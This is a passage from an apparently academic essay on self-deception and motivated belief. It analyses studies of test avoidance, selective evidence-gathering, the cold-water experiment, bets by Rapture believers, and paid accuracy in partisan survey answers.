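Oster and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which untested people choose their beliefs. A hopeful belief makes the years of waiting more pleasant, but leads to worse plans if the person turns out to be ill. In the simplest version, good health is worth 1, and planning for the wrong outcome costs Φ whether the person is ill or well. The pleasure of looking forward to an outcome counts δ times as much as the outcome itself. An untested person then does best to believe that she is healthy, and plan accordingly, as long as her real chance of having the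 mutation is below

p* = 0.5 + δ(1 + Φ) / 4Φ

If Φ is 0.9 and δ is 0.8, p* is about 0.92, so she should live as if she were healthy until her probability of having the disease reaches about 92%. If that probability were 50%, the test would be worth only a twentieth of the value of good health to her, so a small cost or inconvenience would be enough to put her off.

In the model, a person takes her real chances into account when choosing the best belief, but this need not involve hidden knowledge. At the outset, her real chances are the even odds that everyone in the study openly knew about. Oster and colleagues also say that "choosing" a belief may involve only ignoring signs that contradict it. The model explains people's behavior better than their stated beliefs. It predicts that people at even odds will put their risk at zero, but on average they put it at about 40%.

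A simpler explanation for some of the behavior is that people who are unsure may put off retiring because they can still retire later, whereas it is hard to get a career back. Oster and colleagues calculate that this could explain why people with a 90% chance of the disease plan as if they were healthy only if wrongly planning for illness were at least nine times as bad as wrongly planning for health. They asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire too early or too late, and the answers split evenly. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because none of the 300 had to imagine a fatal disease.

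The disease may also be partly responsible. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that it damages brain regions that people need to notice their own impairments. In one study of people who knew they carried the mutation, half of those who developed visible symptoms were unaware of them at first. Such unawareness could explain why people with the clearest signs were the most likely to say they had no risk. If so, we can't treat their optimism as wishful thinking or as a sign that they secretly knew the truth.

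People with the clearest signs of Huntington's disease were the most likely to take the test for it. If people avoided the test only when they already believed they had the disease, this group should have avoided it most. People who openly accept that they are ill often want the test as confirmation, for instance to support a disability claim. In separate data, 75% of people who noticed symptoms before testing went on to take the test. Someone who knows the answer has little to fear from the result, though a person with hidden knowledge might still avoid the test because the result would make her face what she knows. The Huntington data suggest that avoidance is most common among people who are unsure.

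### Avoidance that would be more telling

Avoidance is better evidence when looking would have been easier than not looking. If the teacher's email opens by itself and Ellen closes it within a second, she has noticed it, and closing it saved her no work. She is probably avoiding the news, but she may only suspect what it is rather than know.

It also helps to know which sources Ellen avoids. Suppose she happily discusses the quiz with her classmates and reads the general feedback, but never looks at her own mark, the only thing that would settle the matter. Laziness doesn't easily explain this, but a wish to stay uncertain could, as it did when Watson did the same with his genome. People who want to stay uncertain have good reason to avoid exactly the sources that would end the uncertainty.

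Her avoidance would be stronger evidence if it depended on the news itself. Suppose Ellen fails five of ten quizzes and gets ten emails with identical subject lines. She opens only the five that contain passing marks. The chance of picking the right five by luck is 1 in 252, so she almost certainly has some idea of which quizzes went badly, even if she says they all went well. This doesn't prove that she believes she failed any of them, because she would sort the emails the same way if she put her chance of failing at 5% for some quizzes and 30% for the others.

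Ellen's avoidance can show more than a mild suspicion only if she gives up something that she would get only if the news were good. Suppose every student who passed the course can claim a $500 scholarship by replying to the teacher's email before Friday, and Ellen lets the deadline go by. If reading that she failed would be as bad for her as losing $100, leaving the email unopened makes sense only if she thinks the chance that she failed is above 83%. If it would be as bad as losing $2,000, a chance above 20% is enough. Observers seldom know how much someone dreads bad news. In a study in Malawi by the economist Rebecca Thornton, 20% of people did not collect their HIV test results even though they would have received money for doing so. Some may have been nearly sure they were infected, and others may have thought it unlikely but been terrified of finding out.

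## Selective testing and self-made evidence

People who do take a test can still protect themselves from what it might show. Suppose Ellen has practice quizzes for her biology exam. She might decide she is ready after one good score and stop, or blame a bad score on the noise in the library and try another quiz. She might also answer with her notes open, then treat the high score as a sign that she understands the material.

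If Ellen stops testing herself after one good score, she may miss some bad news, but the news she has seen really is good. If she retakes the test after a bad score, she has seen the bad news and doubts it. If she uses her notes during the test, she has made the good news herself, and it is natural to think that some part of her must know it is worthless as evidence.

### Stopping early and testing again

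Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied the first two behaviors in *Motivated Skepticism* (1992). Volunteers tested their own saliva for an enzyme deficiency with a strip of paper, according to a description by the psychologist Dan Gilbert quoted in Decision Science News. Some were told that the strip would turn green if they were ill, and others that it would turn green if they were healthy. The strip never changed color, so the first group had reason to think they were healthy and the second group had reason to think they were ill.

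The volunteers who got bad news took longer to decide that the test was finished, and they were more likely to test themselves again. They also rated the test as less accurate and thought of more recent irregularities in their lives that might have affected the result. Ditto and Lopez found something similar when people judged another student's intelligence from a stack of cards with unflattering information about him. People who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, but people who disliked him soon stopped.

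None of the volunteers could have secretly known that they had the deficiency, because Ditto and Lopez had invented it. Those who tested themselves again had seen the first result and wanted to know whether it was right, so they weren't hiding it from themselves either.

Wanting a second test after a bad result can be sensible. Suppose 5% of people have a deficiency and the test is wrong 10% of the time. Someone with a bad result then has only a 32% chance of having the deficiency, so she should check. After a good result the chance is less than 1%, so there is little reason to retest. Healthy young people would therefore retest more often after bad news even if they had no bias.

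Retesting misleads people when they forget how many tries a good result took. If a test misses one in five people who are ill, an ill woman who takes it up to three times, stopping at the first good result, has a 49% chance of getting one. She would be wrong to trust that result as much as one from a single test, but her mistake may be about statistics rather than her health.

### The cost of being wrong

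James Friedrich argued in 1993 that people test ideas in whatever way best protects them from the mistakes they would consider most serious. Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman developed a similar account in 1996, in which people stop looking for evidence once they are confident enough of an answer, and need more confidence when a mistake would be more serious.

Suppose Ellen would be miserable if she wrongly decided she was failing, but would lose little for now if she wrongly decided she was passing. She might accept that she is passing once she is 70% sure, but want to be 95% sure before accepting that she is failing. Say she starts at even odds, and each practice quiz triples the odds that she is passing if she scores well, or that she is failing if she scores badly. One good score makes her 75% sure she is passing, so she stops taking quizzes. If her scores are bad, she needs three in a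 row to accept that she is failing, because two make her only 90% sure.

Ellen behaves this way without believing, at any level, that she is failing. She only has to dread one mistake more than the other. The account also covers people who search in the opposite direction, such as a parent who has just seen that the baby is breathing and goes back to check again. But it can fit almost any pattern of searching if researchers infer what a person dreads from how she searches, so they need separate evidence of what she dreads.

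William von Hippel and Robert Trivers, who think that self-deception evolved to help people deceive others, concede that someone who stops gathering evidence early may never represent the truth. If Ellen's first score is good and she looks no further, she may not know, even unconsciously, that she is failing. Critics of their theory had asked whether self-deception requires two representations of reality. In *Reflections on self-deception*, von Hippel and Trivers (2011) concluded that neither this question nor nine others required major changes to the theory.

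Early stopping also raises a problem for one of Mele's four conditions, that the person's evidence must favor the unwelcome truth. If Ellen has seen only one good score, her evidence favors the welcome answer. Mele does not insist on this condition, and he allows that people can deceive themselves by gathering evidence selectively, even if that evidence supports their belief.

### Fishing for good news

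It is hard to tell from the saliva experiment whether people searched selectively or gave bad news too little weight. Chen and Heese (2020), in *Fishing for Good News*, separated the two by telling people exactly how much weight to give bad news. They had 496 people in Bonn choose between two options, X and Y, one of which would cost another participant €4. For about half of them, X paid the chooser an extra €1.25. Everyone knew at the start that X had a 35% chance of being the harmless option.

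Before choosing, people could have a computer draw balls from a box of 100, as many times as they liked and for free. The box held 60 white balls and 40 black ones if X was harmless, and the reverse if it was harmful. After each draw, the screen showed the correct new probability that X was harmless. A white ball on the first draw raised it from 35% to 45%, and a black ball lowered it to 26%.

When they had drawn more black balls than white, people who stood to gain from X were 25% less likely to stop after any given draw than people who did not. When they had drawn more white than black, they were 15% more likely to stop. The pattern was stronger among people who did well on a short reasoning test, which suggests that it was deliberate rather than the result of confusion.

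In Chen and Heese's model, a person wants the money but also wants to believe that she has done no harm. After bad news, she gains by looking further, because she may find a reason to take the money, or at least become surer that she is right to give it up. After good news, she has something to lose. In one version, her discomfort is g(1 − q)² when she is confident to degree q that her choice is harmless, and X pays her an amount r that is smaller than g. Her best plan is then to stop and take the money once her confidence that X is harmless reaches

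q* = √(1 − r/g)

but to give the money up only when she is certain that X is harmful. If r is 19% of g, she takes the money once she is 90% sure. With nothing to gain, she would want certainty either way. These are unequal thresholds of the kind that Trope and Liberman proposed.

Nobody in this experiment had hidden knowledge. Someone who drew two white balls, stopped and took the money was about 55% confident that she was doing no harm, which is what the evidence she had seen justified. She chose not to find out more, but she didn't deceive herself about the evidence she had.

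Her way of searching did not clearly hurt anyone, either. The other participant escaped the loss 68% of the time when the chooser had something to gain and 73% of the time when she did not, a difference that could be due to chance. In the version of the study published in 2026, Chen and Heese report no evidence that the selfish motive made others worse off. They suggest that fishing for good news is the reason, since people who kept drawing after bad news sometimes learned enough to choose the harmless option. People who are willfully ignorant decline the information altogether, so they never get that chance.

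Other research suggests that people search this way mainly when their self-image is at stake. In *Protecting the Ego* (Castagnetti and Schmacker, 2020), people chose what kind of feedback to receive about how their IQ ranked against others'. Compared with people learning about a random number, they chose feedback that was less informative and in which bad news stood out less, and they then gave the bad news less weight. But *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024), which tested more than 1,500 people on pleasant and unpleasant facts that weren't about them, such as cancer survival rates and infant mortality, found no tendency to trust good news more than bad.

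### The cold-water experiment

The best-known study of people producing favorable evidence about themselves is Quattrone and Tversky's *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984). According to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they recruited 38 undergraduates for what they said was research on the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until the pain became intolerable. The experimenters then told the students that some people are born with a type of heart that causes poorer health and a shorter life, and showed them charts of how long people with each type lived.

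Researchers had students hold an arm in cold water, then told some of them that people with healthy hearts can stand the cold longer after exercise, and told the others that people with healthy hearts can stand it for less time. Everyone pedaled an exercise bike for a minute and put an arm back in the water. Most of the students now kept it there for longer or shorter than before, depending on which they had heard was healthy. Changing how long they kept an arm in cold water couldn't improve their hearts, so they were changing only a sign of good health.

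Afterwards, 29 of the 38 students denied having tried to change their times and nine admitted it. More than half had shifted, so at least 11 must have shifted and then denied trying to. Most of the deniers concluded that they had the healthy type of heart, while the admitters were pessimistic about theirs.

This difference is some evidence that the deniers were sincere. A student who knows that she forced herself to stay in the water has no reason to find the result reassuring, and the admitters were not reassured. But a student who lied about trying might also have claimed to feel healthy to keep her story consistent. The admitters may also have been more anxious or more candid to begin with.

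Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to shift their times but also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. They concluded that these students stayed unaware because they wanted to accept the diagnosis. This would meet all four of Gur and Sackeim's criteria. At most, though, the students secretly knew that they had tried to shift their times. They could not have known which type of heart they had, because the experimenters had made the types up.

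### Acting from a motive without knowing it

Mele accepts that the students tried to shift their times and that most of the deniers were sincere, but he sees no need to attribute the second belief to them. To explain why a student kept her arm in the water, we only have to suppose that she wanted a healthy heart and thought a longer time would be a sign of one. We don't also have to suppose that she believed this was why she was doing it.

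Mele compares the student to Ann, who wants her parents' love and thinks they would love her if she were a successful lawyer. That wish moves her to enroll in law school, but she does not believe, even unconsciously, that it did. She believes she is enrolling only because the law interests her. Mele says that to show the students must have had the hidden belief, Quattrone and Tversky would have to defend the general claim that people always recognize at some level what motivates them, which they do not try to do.

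Mele also explains how a student could come to believe she had not tried. Most people think they cannot control their pain thresholds. A student who wants to trust her result may have that thought vividly in mind and pay little attention to signs of effort, such as how much the water hurts.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, object that this explanation attributes too much to motivation, since motivation would have to create false evidence as well as bias how people interpret real evidence. They argue that whatever makes a student change her time must register both how long she would naturally have lasted and how long she is pretending to last.

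A person may not have to register her natural limit in order to exceed it. A runner who badly wants to win will put up with more pain than she would in training, but she doesn't first work out when she would otherwise have slowed down. Similarly, a student could stay in the water until she felt that she had beaten her time from the first trial. Even if some process in her brain tracked her natural limit, we would need a further argument to show that she had a belief about it.

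Some of the students may have been telling the truth when they denied trying to endure the cold longer, because expecting less pain can make people feel less of it. A student who assumed that her heart was healthy, and had heard that healthy people can stand the cold longer after exercise, might therefore have found the second immersion easier without trying.

Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) tested the same idea in four dot-tracking experiments, reported in *Self-deception requires vagueness*. They argue that people can fool themselves about the meaning of their own actions only when the situation is vague enough for them to treat something they did as something they merely observed. The cold-water task meets this condition because there is no exact moment at which pain becomes intolerable. Ellen's open notes do not, because she can hardly regard looking up an answer as something that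 happened to her. The dot-tracking experiments extend Quattrone and Tversky's idea but do not repeat their procedure or check how many students would deny trying.

### Self-signaling

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec offer a theory of what the students were doing. They begin with a doctoral student who had produced nothing in about six years. Over sherry, she told her friends she would finish her dissertation within the year. One of them said with a smile that she would never finish, and she threw her drink in his face. She may have believed her own announcements, or she may have understood her prospects and resented hearing them spelled out.

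Their model allows for both. It separates a person's deep belief, which guides what she does and says, from her stated belief and from her experienced belief, which determines how she feels afterwards. She can't inspect her deep belief directly, so she learns about herself partly by watching what she does, much as she would learn about someone else. This gives her a reason to do things that would be good signs. In the model, she chooses the action x with the highest total value:

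V(x) = u(x) + λ Σ v(t) p(t | x)

In the cold-water experiment, u(x) is how pleasant or unpleasant a participant finds keeping her arm in the water for x seconds. Each t is something she might discover about herself, v(t) is how good it would be to discover it, and p(t | x) is how likely she would think it was after lasting x seconds. The number λ measures how much she cares about this kind of news. Suppose λ is 1, every extra ten seconds of cold lowers u by 1 unit, and learning for certain that she was healthy would be worth 10 units. If staying in longer would raise her confidence that she is healthy from 0.5 to 0.8, the news is worth 3 units, and she will put up with up to 30 extra seconds.

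In one version of the model, a person takes her own actions at face value. She doesn't notice that she wanted a good result, so she believes it. In the other version, she recognizes her motive and discounts the result, but she may still take the action. For example, a doctoral student may not believe herself when she says that she will finish on time, but she would fully believe herself if she said that she wouldn't. She keeps making the hopeful announcement to avoid making the other one.

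This explains the nine admitters, who tried to get a good result and weren't comforted by it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think such failures are awkward for the deflationary view, because a bias that changes no beliefs is hardly a bias. But the deflationary view doesn't have to count the admitters as self-deceived, because they knew they had tried to get a good result and drew the right conclusion.

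The model also assumes that people have deep beliefs they can't inspect, so it can't be evidence that they do. A deep belief also doesn't have to be knowledge. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec apply the model to a husband who is unsure how to read signs that his wife may be having an affair. His deep belief could be a credence of 0.3, which is only a suspicion.

### Guessing and then looking

To test the model, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec showed 100 Korean characters to 85 Princeton students who did not know the script. The students classified each character as more male-like or more female-like, and earned two cents whenever they agreed with the majority of an earlier group. They then went through the same characters in a new order. This time they guessed the gender of each character before it appeared, and classified it after seeing it. They earned two cents for each correct guess and each correct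 classification, but didn't learn how they were doing until the end.

The guesses were blind, so they could be right only about half the time. Suppose a student guesses "male" and then sees a character she had earlier called female. She can call it female again and admit she guessed wrong, or call it male and feel that she guessed right. Calling it male can't make the guess correct, because the earlier group's votes had already settled the answer. To vary the temptation, the experimenters offered $40 bonuses to the three students with the most accurate classifications in one group, and to the three with the most accurate guesses in the other.

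The model predicts that students will bias their classifications more when they care more about their guesses. Let a be the value to a student of a correct guess and c the value of a correct classification. If she guesses "male" but is then sure that the character is female, she earns c by calling it female but learns that her guess was wrong. A student who always confirms her guesses learns nothing from doing so, and can go on thinking that each one has a 50% chance of being right. Keeping that hope is worth λa/2 to her, so she will confirm even guesses she is sure are wrong if λ is greater than 2c/a.

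The results fit the prediction. When the bonuses were for guesses, students reversed their earlier classification 49% of the time if doing so made the guess look right, but only 16% if it made the guess look wrong. When the bonuses were for classifications, the figures were 40% and 22%. Individually, 73% of students in the first group and 53% in the second showed a statistically significant bias.

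The 30 most biased students were at first the most accurate, agreeing with the earlier group on 66.2% of characters, but their agreement fell to 62.8% the second time. At two cents a character, the drop cost each of them about seven cents. The experiment shows that people will distort their judgments for no real gain, but not that they will pay much to do it.

The students with a moderate bias confirmed about 63% of their guesses and felt more confident after doing so. Those with the strongest bias confirmed 76%, far too many for blind guesses, but felt no more confident. They also answered especially quickly when they confirmed a guess. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that the moderately biased students believed their own answers, while the most biased at some level knew better and disregarded the evidence.

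The fast answers have another, more ordinary possible explanation. A student who guesses "male" and then calls the character male without looking closely will confirm most of her guesses, answer quickly and feel no more confident. She also has less reason to look closely when the $40 depends only on her guesses, so carelessness could explain part of the difference between the two groups. It would not explain why the moderately biased students became more confident, or why the most biased ones had worked so carefully in the first round.

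The experimenters did not measure whether the students were aware of their bias, and never asked them to deny it. Some of those who called three in four of their guesses correct may have known that they were flattering themselves. The experimenters could have checked this by asking the students, before they saw their scores, how many of their guesses were right, and paying them for an accurate answer. If a student who had been calling 76% of her guesses correct now said 50 out of 100, that would have shown that she knew she had been overcounting, though not that she had ever hidden it from herself.

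## Bets, hedges and paid answers

In the experiment with Korean characters, the most biased students lost only about seven cents each by flattering themselves. People have more reason to act on what they really think when a mistake would cost them a lot of money. Suppose Ellen says she can't possibly fail biology, and a classmate offers her a ticket that pays $100 if she fails. If she buys it for $20, she evidently thinks she could fail.

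### What a bet can show

Let p be Ellen's credence that she will fail. She can expect the ticket to pay her 100p dollars on average. If she is neutral to risk, meaning that she cares only about her average gain, she will pay $20 for it only if

100p ≥ 20, which means p ≥ 0.2

A credence of 0.2 is only a suspicion, so Ellen could buy the ticket and still sincerely say that she expects to pass. She would also buy it if she knew she was failing. The highest price she would pay is more informative. If it is $30, her credence is about 0.3, and if it is $95, she is nearly sure she is failing.

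Ellen may not want to name her highest price, because her classmate could then charge her that much. In a solution that Becker, DeGroot and Marschak published in 1964, Ellen names her highest price, and her classmate then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is lower than hers, she buys the ticket at that price. Otherwise there is no sale. She does best to be honest, because naming too low a price could make her miss a ticket she wanted and naming too high a price could make her overpay.

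Few people are neutral to risk, and this can shift the result in either direction. Suppose Ellen has $200 in savings, and each extra dollar matters less to her the more she has (her utility is logarithmic). If failing would cost her nothing, she should pay $20 for the ticket only if her credence is at least 0.24. If failing would mean paying $100 to retake the course, she should buy the ticket at a credence as low as 0.15, because it would pay her just when she was short of money. For the same reason, people buy fire insurance even though they expect to pay in more than they get back. A hedge, such as Dr. Androvna's will, is therefore weaker evidence of belief than a pure gamble at the same price.

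Loyalty also keeps people from betting on what they believe. Many football fans won't bet against their own team, even when they expect it to lose. If buying the ticket would make Ellen feel that she had given up on herself, and she would pay $15 to avoid that feeling, she will buy it only if her credence is at least 0.35. Her refusal would then be weaker evidence of what she believes, and with small stakes it might be no evidence at all. If the ticket cost 20 cents and paid $1, she could gain at most 80 cents, so she would refuse it even if she were certain that she was failing.

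### A bet on the end of the world

Harold Camping, an American radio host, predicted that on May 21, 2011, God would take the saved to heaven. Everyone else would suffer five months of disasters before the world ended in October. His followers said they were sure, and some reportedly spent their savings or wound down their businesses. If they secretly knew that life would go on as usual, money payable after May 21 should have tempted them.

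In *The Economics of Faith*, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012) offered money to followers of Harold Camping, who had predicted the date of the Rapture. The researchers set up a table outside his Bible study in Alameda, California, on two Sundays shortly before that date. For comparison, they recruited Seventh-day Adventists from a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon, but they don't claim to know when.

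Each participant saw a picture of 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks than $5 today. Coin tosses determined whether these choices counted. If they did, the researchers drew a ball. Participants who had circled the amount on that ball got a check for it, dated four weeks later. The others got a $5 check they could cash at once. This is a version of the 1964 method, so nobody could gain by misstating their preferences.

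The 29 Adventists behaved like slightly impatient people. Half of them would wait four weeks for $7 or less, and on average they required about $20. Of the 23 followers of Camping, 22 turned down every amount below $500, and the other required $200.

If we ignore impatience, someone who prefers $5 now to $500 later must think there is less than a 1 in 100 chance of being able to use the later money, so they must be more than 99% sure of the prophecy. Augenblick and colleagues allowed for impatience by assuming that the followers, like the median Adventist, would value $7 in a month as much as $5 now. This lowers the figure to 98.6%. By the same calculation, even the follower who wanted $200 was about 96.5% sure.

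Augenblick and colleagues argue that these figures would be too low if followers were risk-averse. In their model, a believer saves nothing for the time after May 21, so she would badly need the $500 if the world did not end. A follower with a steady job would need it less, but this makes little difference. If she spends $2,000 a month and the value of money to her grows with its logarithm, refusing the $500 still implies a credence of about 98.9%, ignoring impatience.

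Other explanations for the refusals are less convincing. The Adventists accepted the same postdated checks, which makes it less likely that the followers refused because they didn't trust the researchers to honor them. The study also probably didn't attract unusually devout people. Some people in both groups declined to take part because it seemed like gambling or like work on the Sabbath, which suggests that the strictest believers stayed away.

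The experiment was less able to detect slight doubt. A follower who privately thought there was a 5% chance that life would go on would have valued a later $500 check at $25 on average, $20 more than the $5 check he could cash at once. His choice had at most an even chance of counting, so he expected to lose at most $10 by refusing the later check. He might have accepted that loss to avoid admitting his doubt on paper, especially if he believed that only complete faith would save him.

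A follower who secretly knew that the prophecy was false had more to lose. Anyone who circled every amount above $5 would win $79 on average if the choice counted. The choice had a 50% chance of counting for some participants and only a 6% chance for others. A follower who was 90% sure that life would go on would have given up about $33 by refusing everything in the first group, but only about $4 in the second. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. With only 23 followers, the experiment can't rule out rare exceptions, but there was no sign that many of them knew the prophecy was false.

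Circling amounts on a form takes conscious thought, so a follower might have answered according to the belief he was aware of, whatever else he believed. The task would therefore not have detected a belief that affects only people's feelings or reflexes.

The followers' later behavior also suggests that they were sincere. Many said goodbye to one another on an online message board in the days before May 21. Two hours after the Rapture was supposed to begin, the board's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay arguing that Camping had misread the time and that the Rapture would come at midnight in Jerusalem. When midnight passed, someone pointed out that they had forgotten daylight saving time.

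### Paying partisans for accurate answers

Researchers have used money much more often to test whether people believe what they say about politics. A Republican who thinks the economy is doing well may still call it terrible in a survey because a Democrat is president. Political scientists call this expressive responding. If it is common, many people who seem to be deceiving themselves are only showing support for their party, and their denials are not sincere.

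Some people clearly give answers they know are wrong. After Donald Trump's first inauguration, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed people photographs of his crowd and Barack Obama's, and asked which crowd was larger. Trump's was plainly smaller, but about 15% of Republicans chose it, compared with 4% of Democrats. Most of the difference probably came from people who could see the right answer and gave the wrong one.

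In 2015, teams led by John Bullock and Markus Prior each reported that Democrats and Republicans disagreed less about factual questions when they were paid for correct answers. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar later found that payment reduced disagreement by about a third on topics such as climate change, gun sales and unemployment. The average reduction across 23 American tests of this kind is also roughly a third.

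Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn't Cheap*, found a much larger effect. They asked about 1,000 Americans in September 2024, and about 1,000 in March 2025, to predict inflation over the next year. Some participants would receive a fixed $4 a year later, and others up to $10 depending on how accurate they were. Payment for accuracy brought the parties' average forecasts closer together both before and after Trump's return to office:

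| Average forecast of inflation | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024, not paid for accuracy | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| September 2024, paid for accuracy | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| March 2025, not paid for accuracy | 14.9% | −1.6% |
| March 2025, paid for accuracy | 6.3% | −0.6% |

Rholes and Wabitsch also measured how far one party's forecasts would have to move, on average, to match the whole range of the other's. Payment reduced this distance from 8.6 to 2.2 percentage points before the election and from 18.2 to 6.1 afterwards, or by about 70% overall. They conclude that most of the disagreement was "cheap talk", in which people said things they did not believe because it cost them nothing.

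The typical participant changed much less than these figures suggest. In March 2025, the median Democrat predicted 5% inflation without payment for accuracy and 4% with it, while the median Republican's prediction rose from 1.8% to 2%. The gap between them shrank by less than 40%. Payment seems to have worked mainly by discouraging extreme answers. Carelessness alone can't explain those answers, because payment had the most effect on whichever party was out of power. But a Democrat angry about the new president might have sincerely made a hasty, gloomy guess.

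### When payment changes little

Paying for correct answers is harder when people disagree about who decides what is correct. Someone who thinks fraud cost Trump the 2020 election may expect the researchers to disagree, so she can earn the money only by telling them what she thinks they believe. Graham and Yair (2022), in *Expressive Responding and Trump's Big Lie*, avoided this problem by having people bet on future events. Trump's allies predicted that evidence of fraud would keep him in office or return him to it, and anyone could later check whether that had happened.

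In November 2020, Graham and Yair asked 934 Republicans who would be president on January 21. With no money at stake, 26.6% said Trump. They then chose between two tickets for a $100 drawing, one that could win only if Trump was president that day and the other only if Biden was. The Trump ticket was chosen by 20.9%. About a fifth of those who had predicted that Trump would stay in power apparently didn't think it was the most likely outcome.

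In July 2021, Graham and Yair asked whether Trump would return to office by the end of August. Among Republicans who were not offered money, 14.9% said yes. Among those who instead chose a ticket for a $500 drawing, 14.5% bet on his return. When the first group later got the same offer, 13.8% bet on it. Graham and Yair conclude that more than 90% of the Republicans who predicted Trump's return were sincere.

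Both bets had very low stakes. If each drawing had one winner, a ticket was worth about ten cents, so even a little loyalty could have outweighed the money. Some people may also have answered carelessly, without paying attention to the money, and a bet can't test their sincerity. About 8% of Democrats bet on Trump's return, though they had no obvious reason to expect it or to pretend to. If Republicans were equally careless, more than half of those who bet on his return may not have meant it.

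People's choice of ticket also showed only which outcome they thought was more likely. A Republican who gave Trump a 40% chance would choose Biden's ticket, and one who gave him a 60% chance would choose Trump's, even though both were quite unsure. To measure people's doubt, Graham and Yair would have needed to vary the odds.

Graham and Yair found no sign of insincerity when they asked about fraud itself. Neither urging people to answer honestly nor letting them agree with the claim without revealing that they had made a significant difference. For the second method, some people saw a list of statements and said only how many they agreed with, while others saw the same list plus the claim about fraud. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people who accept the claim. By this estimate, 52.7% of Republicans believed that Biden had won only because of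 fraud, compared with 55% who said so when asked directly.

Some people who sincerely blamed fraud were not certain of it. About half of the Republicans who blamed fraud said that it had "definitely" decided the election. The other half said "probably", openly admitting that Biden might have won fairly. When Graham and Yair asked again in a second survey, those who had said "definitely" mostly stayed close to that answer, while the others moved somewhat toward "not sure".

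In 2024, Jonas Stein, Marc Keuschnigg and Arnout van de Rijt reported that payment also left most of the gap between liberals' and conservatives' judgments of unfamiliar political claims in place. The participants probably had no better answer to give because they had never learned the facts.

Graham studied the question again in April and May 2025, according to Dolan's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win* (2025). He asked more than 2,800 Americans to predict economic growth, unemployment and inflation figures that the government had not yet released, and offered some of them $2 for a correct answer. Those offered money tried harder, spending longer on the questions and leaving the survey page more often, perhaps to look something up. Republicans were still more optimistic than Democrats, by 0.38 standard deviations with payment and 0.44 without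 it, and the difference between those two gaps could be due to chance.

Graham and Rholes and Wabitsch reached opposite conclusions from forecasts made only weeks apart. Their methods may explain part of the difference. Rholes and Wabitsch paid more and rewarded people for being close, whereas Graham's participants earned money only for an exact answer. The measure that produced the 70% figure was also sensitive to extreme forecasts. We can't infer from either result how people would answer a question about something they already knew, because nobody yet knew what inflation or unemployment would be.

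### Why payment changes answers

Suppose Ellen tells a friend that she got a B on her last quiz. When the friend offers her $50 to state her grade correctly, she says it was a D. She may have been lying the first time, in which case her first answer was insincere. She may have said B out of habit and only now thought about how many questions she left blank. Or she may have seen the D on her screen last week, put it out of her mind, and remembered it only when she had a reason to.

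The friend hears the same two answers in all three cases, but Ellen already had the answer without being aware of it only in the third. In the second, she had good evidence but had not yet drawn the obvious conclusion.

The economist Bryan Caplan prefers the second explanation for the 2015 results. In a blog post, *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, he argues that partisans sincerely believe their unpaid answers but "exert more intellectual self-discipline when the price of error rises". He finds it implausible that people who seem convinced are deliberately lying, and thinks they are more likely being lazy. He bases this partly on introspection. The crowd photographs are a clear counterexample, since no one needed self-discipline to see which crowd was larger. But his explanation fits questions about the economy better, because most people have to work out an answer from whatever comes to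 mind.

Both 2015 teams also tried asking people to answer honestly or accurately, and paying them worked no better. People who wanted to cheer for their party could have ignored the request without losing any money. Perhaps many of them did not much want to mislead anyone, or had not thought carefully about the question until they were asked to. Those who were lying may also have stopped once the researchers made clear that they wanted a straight answer.

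Rholes and Wabitsch assume that paying people to be accurate removes cheap talk but leaves genuine bias. This assumption makes it easy to divide the gap into cheap talk and bias, but it may overstate the share that is cheap talk. If payment makes people think more carefully, it can reduce genuine bias too. Rholes and Wabitsch themselves suggest that politically motivated reasoning partly responds to incentives.

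Researchers can separate lying from lack of thought by varying when they mention the money. If Ellen's friend lets her think about her quiz and settle on an answer before offering the $50, and she then immediately says D, she was probably about to lie. If she changes her mind only after several minutes of counting blank questions, she probably hadn't worked it out before. Neither result would show that she had been hiding the D from herself, because her friend would also need to know that she had once seen it and could not recall it when she said B.

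### Paying people to remember bad news

*The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* (Zimmermann, 2020) comes closer to meeting this requirement because its participants had received real news about themselves. They took an IQ test and learned whether they had scored above or below each of three randomly chosen members of their group of ten. Some immediately estimated their chance of being in the top half of the group, and others did so a month later.

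The bad news could be very informative. Someone who began with no idea of her rank and then lost all three comparisons had only about a 2% chance of being in the top half. People lowered their estimates at first after bad news, but a month later its effect had faded, while good news was still raising the estimates of those who had received it. People also remembered the two kinds of news differently, which helps explain why their effects did not last equally.

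This makes the experiment more relevant to hidden knowledge than the saliva test, in which the illness didn't exist, or the inflation forecasts, in which nobody could know the answer. Zimmermann's participants had learned something true and unwelcome, and had believed it enough to change their estimates. The question is whether they still knew it a month later, when they no longer seemed to use it.

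Zimmermann found that paying people for accurate beliefs reduced the effect of motivated reasoning. The implication for memory depends on when people learn about the payment. If they learn about it when they get their results, they have a reason to rehearse a bad result that they might otherwise forget. In that case, payment would keep the memory from fading, and the finding wouldn't show that people who forgot a bad result still had it in memory.

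If participants first hear about the money a month later, it is too late to rehearse. Suppose someone who has just said she can't remember her result is offered a large reward and then correctly reports that she lost all three comparisons. She probably still had the memory, but she might have worked out the answer by reasoning that she would have remembered good news. To rule this out, researchers could ask people who had won one comparison and lost two which of the three people they had beaten. Nobody could work that out just from having forgotten the result.

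Even if she recovered the memory in this way, that would not prove she had known her result all along in the sense relevant to self-deception. People often can't recall a name until they try, and the forgotten name does not influence what they do in the meantime. To show that she had been hiding the result from herself, researchers would also need evidence that it affected her behavior while she couldn't recall it. For example, she might have turned down bets on her rank that she would have accepted if she had really forgotten.

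## Skin responses and the voice-recognition experiments

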